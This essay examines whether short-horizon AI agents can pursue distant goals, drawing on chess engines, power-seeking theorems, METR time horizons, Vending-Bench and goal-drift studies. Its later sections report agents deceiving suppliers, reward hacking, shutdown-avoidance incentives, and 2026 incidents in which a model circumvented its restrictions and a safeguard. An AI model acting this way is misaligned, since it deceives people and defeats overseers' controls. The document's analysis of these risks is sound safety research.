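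The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish labeled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate took three moves or fifteen. When several moves were all rated close to 100%, the program sometimes switched between winning plans and could end up with a draw or even a loss. The estimates near the end of a game were nearly right, but they did not lead the program to checkmate because they included no discount for slower wins. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all looked almost certain to win.

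Later programs play even better without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, describes a network that recognises a fortress, a position the weaker side can hold indefinitely, and that spots a chance to trap a rook. Berliner's programs couldn't detect a trapped bishop, even their own. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a more recent Leela network plays at grandmaster level when it picks moves without searching, and it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Such networks may look ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper networks played better up to about 16 layers, and more layers would give a network more room for step-by-step calculation.

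All of these programs rely on planning that was done in advance. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, a total of 8,864 days, or about 24 years on a single processor. Leela's networks learned from games that the program played against itself using search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another network that plays without search, and its training data also came from Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues add that a network trained in this way needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to become much better than that source.

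Limiting an agent's computation while it runs does not guarantee effective myopia, because the long-range planning may have been done during training. This weakens the argument for safety. The argument still has some support, though, because the planning has to be done at some point, and most long-term goals have no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish to supply the answers.

### Goals nobody has seen achieved

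An agent can learn the value of a chess position from millions of finished games. If nobody has achieved a goal yet, the agent has no successful examples to learn from, but it may be able to estimate values in other ways.

An agent that has a description of its goal and a usable model can work backwards from the goal. Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, do this for robots that have to reach a particular position. Before the robot moves, a planner uses a simplified model to build a tree of possible paths from the goal back towards the robot. The tree records each point's distance from the goal, which the robot can use as a value estimate at the end of a short search. The robot doesn't need to have reached the goal before, but it must stay close to the tree, because it has no estimate for places the planner never visited and can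 get lost there.

An agent can also estimate long-term value by combining observations of separate stages. Suppose surveys of different woods show that 40% of saplings survive to age 10, 70% of ten-year-old trees survive to 40, and 80% of forty-year-old trees survive to 100. By the Bellman equation, the value of a sapling is its chance of reaching the next stage times the value of a tree at that stage, so a sapling is worth 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.22 oaks in year 100. Nobody has to follow a single tree for a century, and the manager can have this estimate on its first day, even if the estate has never had an oak. The calculation assumes that a forty-year-old tree's prospects don't depend on how it grew up, and that the next century will resemble the period the surveys cover. If a new disease arrives or the climate changes, 0.22 may be far too high.

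Some goals, perhaps including the first self-sustaining oak wood on Mars, have neither observed stages nor a reliable model. A trained network will still produce a value estimate for any situation, and nothing about the estimate shows that it has no basis. In Bejjani and colleagues' robot, the network gave arbitrary values to actions that never appeared in the solved examples. These could be higher than the values of actions that had worked, so the researchers had to train the network to lower those values. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions that are overestimated in this way. If its designers make it give low estimates to unfamiliar situations, it will mostly stay in familiar ones and may never try the unfamiliar steps that a new goal requires.

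## Subgoals and resources as steps towards a far-off goal

An agent that can't search all the way to its goal and has no good value estimates can still divide the distance into stretches short enough to search. It can also collect resources, such as land and money, that will probably help with the later stretches, whatever they turn out to be.

### Dividing a long plan

*Planning as Search* (Korf, 1987) analysed how much subgoals reduce an agent's search. Suppose an agent has 10 choices at each step and its goal is 20 steps away. There are 10^20 possible sequences, and a computer would need about 3,200 years to try them all at a billion a second. If the agent knows which situations it should reach after 5, 10 and 15 steps, it can search four five-step stretches separately. Each stretch has 10^5 sequences, so there are 4 × 10^5 in total, which the same computer could check in less than a millisecond.

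In general, b choices at each of d steps make b^d sequences, but splitting the steps into k equal stretches leaves only k × b^(d/k) to check. If the stretches stay the same length, doubling the distance only doubles the work. On the estate, subgoals ten days apart would leave about 3.7 million plans to check for the whole century, instead of a number with 11,000 digits. The manager could also plan only as far as the next subgoal and leave the rest until it got there, so its planning depth would never exceed ten days.

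To benefit from subgoals, an agent needs at least a rough idea of where the useful ones are. Suppose it has to guess the three subgoals from 1,000 candidates. There are a billion combinations, and if it searched all four stretches afresh for each one, it would check 4 × 10^14 sequences, still far fewer than the 10^20 it would check without subgoals. With a million candidates, it would check 4 × 10^23, which is more than it would check without subgoals.

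Even correct subgoals can interfere with each other. Korf (1985) gives the example of a Rubik's Cube with two pieces along each edge. The solution naturally divides into subgoals, but every method known at the time had to undo some of them to reach later ones. Foresters do something similar when they cut down healthy young trees to give the others room. A manager that treated "never lose a sapling" as a fixed subgoal might end up with a crowded wood of thin trees.

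An agent can sometimes find subgoals by first solving a simpler version of its problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, a planner can ignore all but the largest disc, decide where that has to go, and then work out how to clear the way for it. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that planning in layers like this can turn an exponential search into a linear one, though under assumptions that would be hard to guarantee in general. The computer scientist Craig Knoblock describes an algorithm that builds the layers by dropping conditions from the problem. The algorithm needs no human adviser, only a definition of the problem that correctly describes what the agent's actions do.

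People seem to combine subgoals with shallow search. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys and colleagues, 2015) found that people planning sequences of moves chose subgoals that cut the computation by nearly as much as possible. Between subgoals, they often searched only part of the way and then took the step that looked best. They still made short-sighted mistakes there, tending to abandon sequences that contained a large loss even when this left them worse off.

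Outside the laboratory, people often get their subgoals from others. A student who wants to be a surgeon in fifteen years doesn't have to work out that she should pass chemistry first, because medical schools publish their entry requirements. The manager of the estate could read in a forestry manual that it should fence before planting and thin the trees after about twenty years.

### Land and money

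No manual can list everything that will happen by year 60. Suppose one of ten equally likely problems will threaten the oaks that year, and fixing any of them will cost £10,000. If the manager spends £10,000 now preparing for one of them, it has a 10% chance of picking the right one. If it saves the money, it can deal with whichever problem arrives, provided that the money keeps its value and somebody sells the remedy. The manager can therefore tell that it will probably be better off with £10,000 without knowing what it will do in year 60.

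A manager that wanted a beech wood, a deer park or a housing estate in year 100 would also do well to save money and buy land. This is an example of instrumental convergence, in which the same means serve many ends. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, resources, better reasoning, better technology and keeping one's present final goals. This helps an agent that can't plan far, because it can use one simple estimate, such as "more land and money is better", for many distant goals. The agent can count its money tonight, and it can learn that money is useful from what people have done with it, even if nobody has ever grown oaks on the estate.

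How much a resource is worth to an agent depends partly on the agent's discount factor. Suppose a field costs £100 and brings in £1 a day for ever, starting tomorrow. With a daily discount factor γ, that income is worth γ/(1 − γ) pounds today. This is £9 with a factor of 0.9, £99 with 0.99 and £999 with 0.999, so only the most patient of these three agents would buy the field for its income. If that agent looks only three days ahead and ignores any later income, it values the field at about £3 and doesn't buy it.

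The agent would buy the field if it also counted what it could sell it for. The price of land is a kind of value estimate that other buyers have already worked out, so the agent can use it without planning far ahead. But an agent whose goal was to be as rich as possible by Wednesday would also buy the field, as long as it could sell it again for £100. Agents with short-term goals can therefore have reason to collect resources, so doing so isn't good evidence of a far-off goal.

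Bostrom describes conditions under which agents may not bother to acquire resources. They may lack the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn them into something useful, or competitors may already have taken everything. These conditions fit many bounded agents better than they fit a superintelligence. He also argues that an agent with a modest goal may still seek many resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about.

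### Power for agents that plan perfectly

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved some of this for reinforcement learning. They define the power of a situation s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s and V*(s), as before, is the most the agent can earn from there. The average runs over many possible reward functions, so power measures how well the agent could do from there if it might have any of many goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off for good has a power of 1/2. A situation from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger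 of two such numbers.

The less an agent cares about later rewards, the less it values the options it will have later. Suppose an agent can either let somebody switch it off, which leaves it in one state for ever, or carry on, which takes it through one state to a choice of nine others to stay in. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The best of the nine final rewards averages 0.9, and the chance that being switched off is the best choice is 0.5 − 0.4γ, where γ is the discount factor. This chance is 50% when γ is 0, 30% when it is 0.5, 14% when it is 0.9 and close to 10% as it approaches 1.

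Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of swapping its rewards between states, so they don't need to assume any particular way of drawing the rewards. When one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps more, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the other. The result for every discount factor requires strict symmetries that few environments have. The conditions are easier to meet when the agent cares only about its average reward over the very long run, because only the states or cycles it could end up in have to match. In many such environments, most reward functions give the agent reason to avoid being switched off.

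These results apply to perfect planners that can see everything relevant in a finite environment. They don't show that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, which the researchers only conjecture for discount factors close to 1. Seeking power can also waste time. In one example, one situation has a power of 3/4 and another has a power of 2/3, yet heading for the less powerful one is best for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

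Turner and colleagues cite a 1976 article by Lionel McKenzie on turnpike theory, which describes a related pattern in models of economic growth. The best long-run plans in these models tend to stay near the same growth path for most of their length, whatever target they have to meet at the end, much as drivers on long journeys take the motorway and turn off near their destinations. How long an agent can stay on the common path depends on how quickly it can turn general resources into what it wants. Oaks take decades to grow, so a manager that spent 95 years getting rich before planting any would have money but only saplings in year 100.

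### Power for agents that don't

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents choose the best policy. They call a decision procedure retargetable if a change in its settings, such as swapping the values of two outcomes, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. For example, suppose a game of Pac-Man has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives with either a cherry or an apple. For every set of values that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two sets that make survival best. Most settings therefore lead the player to survive, and this can hold even for procedures far from optimal.

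A retargetable agent, one whose settings can give it different goals, behaves very differently depending on whether those goals concern its next action or a distant outcome. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down the ladder. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour going down, so it dies under most settings. An agent that chooses by where it will be 1,000 steps later goes down under most settings, because far more outcomes are open to it if it lives.

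The agent that acts on immediate reward supports the argument for safety, since a planner that ignores everything beyond its search shows no special tendency to survive. Similarly, an algorithm that can't find its way out of the game's first room shows no tendency to leave it, whatever reward its designers choose. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable over final outcomes.

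However, an agent doesn't need to search to the end to know that surviving keeps its options open. In the example with nine states, suppose an agent knows the reward for being switched off but can't see the rewards it could reach by carrying on. It has only a rough estimate, from experience with similar tasks, that carrying on usually leads to a reward of about 0.9. If it cares only about the long run, it will accept being switched off when the reward for that is above 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. A perfect planner would accept equally often, and the two make the same choice in about 93% of cases, so this one estimate can replace nearly all the search.

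A measure of an agent's power has to take the agent's abilities into account. Anyone can buy the winning lottery ticket, for example, but nobody can pick it on purpose. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where one side includes options that require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. A perfect planner has more power on that side, but an agent that will never find the right action does better on the other. A shallow planner that only counted possibilities could therefore overvalue power it couldn't use.

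### What the critics dispute

*Instrumental Divergence* (Dmitri Gallow, 2024) argues that some means do serve many goals, but that power isn't one of them in any worrying sense. Gallow says it is easy to make the claim about power true by definition, for example by defining power as the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises another of his arguments, that agents may tend to keep their options open, but taking power from humans could close options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. If the manager drove every neighbour off the land, it couldn't buy acorns from them later.

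In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies with definitions of power that don't mention the agent's own goals. A lottery here assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, and each position an agent might reach gives it a range of lotteries to choose from. The table shows what he proves for an agent that has randomly drawn goals and maximises the average value of its outcomes.

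| Position A gives more power than B if... | Then the agent is... |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | more likely to choose A than B |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range that A offers | almost certain to choose A |
| A offers copies of all B's lotteries, with some outcomes swapped, and more | at least as likely to choose A |
| Copies of B's lotteries, with some outcomes swapped, lie strictly inside A's range | more likely to choose A |

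Tarsney accepts that the first two results have elementary proofs but argues that the results still have consequences. For instance, an agent in the second case would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get from B to A. Survival usually fits one of the first two definitions, because a living agent can normally do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

A shallow planner could recognise this kind of power in the simplest cases. If the manager has £1,000 more in the bank and everything else is the same, it can do everything it could do before, and it can know this without listing those options. But most real choices involve a trade-off, such as giving up £1,000 in cash for a field. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all such choices without more information about the agent's goals.

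His proof uses two options, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, while the rest have 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of being happy rather than 11/12. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Because the better option depends on what the agent wants, neither gives more power to agents in general.

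A shallow planner also has the most trouble with trade-offs, since it may not know what it will need later. It could save money out of habit, but it would find it harder to tell when to start spending. Tarsney thinks that assuming agents seek power will predict behaviour best for agents that could get nearly absolute power, because that would suit almost any goal. He thinks the assumption may predict little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want. A bounded agent is more likely to be in the second situation.

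Thorstad grants that power could help with many goals but doesn't think it follows that agents would pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

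Thorstad also questions whether we can predict how any real agent will behave by counting possible goals. Suppose designers replaced the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent could count sheep in many different ways but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions would now favour going there. If that seems absurd because the agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent will do. He adds that people don't become more likely to rob an old lady just because there are many crimes they could commit against her.

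One answer to the sheep example is to count only differences that matter to the agent's goal. To the manager, all the sheep-counting states are the same if they lead to the same number of oaks. But this requires knowing something about the goal, which is largely what Thorstad and Gallow were asking for. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers choose reward functions carefully rather than at random. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, although he says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

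A shallow planner may also fail to pursue power that would be useful to it, because it first has to notice that power is useful. Bostrom says more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons for seeking power, and Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), attributes the incentive to strategic agents "engaging in suitable types of planning". Land and money are easier for a shallow planner to pursue, because their usefulness is common knowledge and it can acquire them a little at a time. Disempowering humanity would probably take a long and coordinated plan, with setbacks that a shallow planner might not foresee. Even with a value estimate, the formal results give much better support for a bounded agent that steadily accumulates resources than for one that plans a takeover.

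### When the proxy replaces the goal

So far the manager has wanted land and money only for the sake of the oaks. Pursuing a proxy can fail to serve the original goal in two ways. The first is reward hacking, which can happen when designers reward something that only partly matches what they want. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry. It put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the tomatoes, and stopped watering. In the second, the reward matches what the designers want, but the agent may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied it in training. One agent learned to collect keys and open chests with them, but when its designers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

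A manager trained on poor estates, where every pound went into saplings, could make the same mistake. "Get more money" would have been a good rule throughout its training, so it might have learned to value money for its own sake. On a rich estate it would go on earning, and might one day sell the oaks for timber. Until then, it would be hard to distinguish from a manager that wanted oaks. One test would be to offer each manager established trees in exchange for its savings on the last day of the century. Only the manager that wants oaks should accept.

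People often come to value means as ends. Survival helps with almost any goal, and Bostrom observes that people usually also value it for its own sake, though artificial agents need not.

Thorstad expects fewer such mistakes from language models, because they learn from text about nearly every area of human knowledge and can explain why it would be silly to collect keys without opening the chests. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also notes that many examples of learned proxies come from very simple systems, which is a fair reason not to generalise from the key collector. But an answer to a question shows what a model understands, and the main problem is whether that understanding guides its actions when a proxy conflicts with the goal.

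If a resource does become an agent's final goal, the argument for safety fails at a different point. For example, a manager might want, every morning, to have as much land as possible by that evening. Its goal horizon is one day, so it has only short-term goals, consistent with premise 3. But premise 4, that such an agent has little reason to gather power, is false, because gathering land is its goal. The manager needs no long-range plan and no idea what the land is for. It would also never exchange the land for something else, whereas a manager that wanted oaks would give up a field if that left more oaks standing.

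A one-day goal still limits what this manager will do. It won't sell a field today to buy two next year, and it has no reason today to prevent a shutdown its owner has planned for next week.

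## What current AI systems show

No one has given an AI system a century-long task such as managing an oak wood. In the closest test, a language-model agent runs a vending machine for one simulated year. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of other questions. Because people use "long-horizon" to describe planning depth, the goal horizon and proxies, it matters which of the three each result concerns.

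### The length of tasks

The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

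| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR (2026) published the first four rows in January, five weeks before correcting a mistake that had affected its measurements. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Since 2019, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days, a factor of less than 4 a year. Since 2024, it has doubled about every 89 days, a factor of about 17 a year.

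The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because only 31 of the test's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of those and used estimated times for the rest. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

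METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program can check the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own research without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose quickly, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even in October, the agents failed at slightly more than half of the shorter tasks, although a model released eight months earlier had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR measure different tasks, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

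Time horizons measure capability. They do not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. They also do not measure an agent's goal horizon. A forester could do a twelve-hour survey of a wood equally well whether they care about the state of the trees in a century or only about getting paid on Friday.

The evidence is indirect even for planning depth. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them among themselves. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An engineer can't plan all of that work at the start, so they deal with each problem as it appears and remember what they have tried. A system could get much better at this without looking any further ahead.

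### Long tasks from reliable short steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how far reliability alone can take an agent. They suppose that it gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives

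t = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, and with 99.99%, about 6,930. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the agent's score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that required no planning from the models. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested over many turns, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

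Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because the models were reading their own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more errors later. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and they could do many more steps in a single turn. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, this requires an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and about 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference too small to show up in an ordinary test.

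Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also notes that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string the steps together. This fits the reply to the safety argument, since an agent could then carry through a long project while working out consequences only a short way ahead. If the estate manager made one decision a day and any mistake was fatal, the manager would need to be right about 99.998% of the time for an even chance of lasting the century. Most mistakes with a deer fence are easy to fix, so the accuracy actually needed is lower.

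But somebody has to choose the steps. In the experiment the researchers chose them, as a forestry manual might for the manager, and a manager that reliably carried out the wrong steps would not get oaks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers tasks that a program cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

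To judge whether a test design is worth pursuing, a model needs a value estimate, meaning an estimate of how useful the design will be later. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Current systems therefore probably estimate value well where feedback is quick and poorly where it is slow, as it is with an oak wood.

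### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on running a simulated vending machine, which involves a great many simple tasks. The agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. The successor test, *Vending-Bench 2* from the company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. It goes bankrupt if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day.

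In Vending-Bench, the agent is told to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and that only the balance at the end counts. The better agents make good progress towards this goal, although it is a year away. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The older Opus 5 had averaged more than Opus 5.5, at $11,182. The best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and are good at getting low prices.

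The vending business results probably don't show that agents look a year ahead. An agent learns within days or weeks whether an order made money, and a business that makes money most weeks will have money at the end of the year, so weekly profit is an excellent proxy for the yearly goal. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the sale, and that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. The vending business is good evidence that agents can use proxies to pursue a goal a year away, but weak evidence about how far ahead they plan.

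The scores also don't show whether the year-long deadline affects what the agent does. A researcher could run the test twice, counting the balance after three months in one run and after twelve in the other, and compare what the agent buys in the first few weeks. An agent that takes the deadline into account should make more slow investments when the deadline is later. The last weeks would also be informative, because stock left in the machine on the final day is worth nothing to an agent that wants the highest balance that night. An agent that kept restocking as usual would be following a habit of good shopkeeping rather than pursuing that goal.

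Some of the proxies are dishonest tactics that don't take much foresight. Andon Labs found that all three models it had newly tested deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Grok had written the concealment down as a policy, so it no longer needed to work out the consequences each time.

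Other failures look like misjudgements about the situation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine test, remembered reading the paper about it, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came 12th. Its awareness of the test complicates all such evidence, because an agent that believes it is being tested may be trying to impress the examiner, in which case its purchases are weak evidence of how it would treat real money.

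In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up had made four and lost $177. Choosing what business to start is more like choosing a research direction than like restocking a vending machine, and it takes longer to find out whether the choice was good.

### Goals that drift

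An agent can work towards a distant outcome only if its goal lasts that long. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, which is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. They gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, or had them pursue another goal first as a means to the original one. Some runs lasted for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and something in their surroundings pushed them away from the goal. One cause seems to be that, as the text in front of an agent gets longer, the agent increasingly continues the patterns in it.

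This matters for proxies as well as for the goal horizon. Suppose the estate manager spends its first two years selling timber to pay for saplings. Its record then consists of timber sales, and it may keep selling. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests learned its mistake in training, but an agent that starts with the right goal can develop the same kind of mistake during a single run.

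Newer models are better at keeping to a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and recent models kept to that goal even under pressure. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued its drift. An estate run by a new agent every few years could lose its goal in this way, even if each agent would have kept the goal on its own.

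*Inherited Goal Drift* also points out that agents have been bad at sticking to any goal over a long run, which has limited the danger that they will carry out a long deception. This protection doesn't depend on how far ahead an agent can plan, and it is unlikely to last, because an agent that forgets what its user wanted is not much use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that one model stayed within its users' wishes for longer after it was trained to remember better. Better memory can therefore preserve either a harmful goal or a useful restriction, depending on what the agent had to remember.

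### Looking ahead inside the model

Language models first learn by predicting text one token at a time, and each prediction gets its own score. In a transformer, however, the computation for a later token can reuse intermediate results from earlier ones. Training that improves a later prediction can therefore change those earlier computations, so the model may learn to prepare for tokens beyond the next one.

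Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two ways a language model's computation at one token could help with later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because a later token will need it, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With "breadcrumbs", the model doesn't prepare for later tokens, but what helps with the next token happens to help with them too. They built an artificial task that required pre-caching, and the transformers they trained on it learned to pre-cache. Small models trained on ordinary language hardly did so, while larger ones seemed to do it more.

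Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in 2025 that a model writing rhymed verse picks the rhyme word before writing the line that leads up to it. Training scored the model's predictions one token at a time, but the model had learned to look ahead to the end of the line.

How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information about later tokens is present before a model starts its answer. For text generated from an artificial grammar, where most constraints are local, the information was mainly about the next few tokens. When the task was to find a path through a network, where a wrong first step can lead to a dead end, the models had comparatively more information about later steps. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews similar findings outside language. The chess network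 Leela represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead, and an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban represents the sequence of pushes that will solve the puzzle. In most of these studies the researchers decided in advance how far ahead to test, so the figures are not upper limits.

All of this concerns planning depth, and it shows that training on short-term scores can produce some lookahead. The distances are tiny compared with the 36,500 days to the estate's target. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting can consider much more than a line of verse, and anyone can read how far its written plan extends. The finding about rhyme does not bear on goal horizons, because a rhyme at the end of the line is about as short-term as a goal can be.

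### Asking models to choose between sooner and later

A researcher can ask an agent questions to learn about its goal horizon. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a method from behavioural economics, in which the model must choose between a reward soon and a different reward later. From many such choices, researchers can fit a discount curve, as economists do for people. They also have to check that the curve stays the same when the context changes.

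Language models are often inconsistent when they choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this choice with amounts of up to about $85. Someone who discounts consistently should choose the later sum more often as the extra money increases, and less often as the delay gets longer. Most of the models, including several trained to reason, did not show this pattern. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 compared the dates first, and considered the amounts only if the dates were the same. Its estimated discount rate was also higher when the questions were in languages that require speakers to mark the future tense. A final goal should not depend on the language of the question, so these rates probably describe how a model continues a certain kind of text.

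Even if a newer model answered questions about money now or money later with perfect consistency, its answers would be a poor guide to its goal horizon, because anyone who can invest money has a reason to want it sooner. A manager that cared only about oaks in year 100 would take £1,000 today over £1,000 next year and buy saplings with it. A better test of what the manager cares about would be a choice between outcomes that nobody can invest, such as ten living oaks in year 50 or twelve in year 100.

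Such answers may not predict behaviour. A model might prefer $55 today to $85 next month in a survey, and then tie up most of its cash in stock for a month when it runs the vending machine. To find out which choice reflects its goal, researchers could offer it contracts inside the vending business, like the one that trades the manager's timber today for oaks in year 90. If the model's survey answers didn't predict which contracts it accepted, its conduct in the business would be better evidence of its goal.

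### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence about goals comes from agents' unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's July 2026 post describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but the task's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions to do so. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and got around a safeguard that had blocked its first attempt.

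OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole runs. It later restored limited access, and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. It chose to monitor whole runs because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. This supports Osogami's concern with the length of action sequences. Neither case required a goal beyond the current task, and persistence achieved much of what would otherwise have required foresight.

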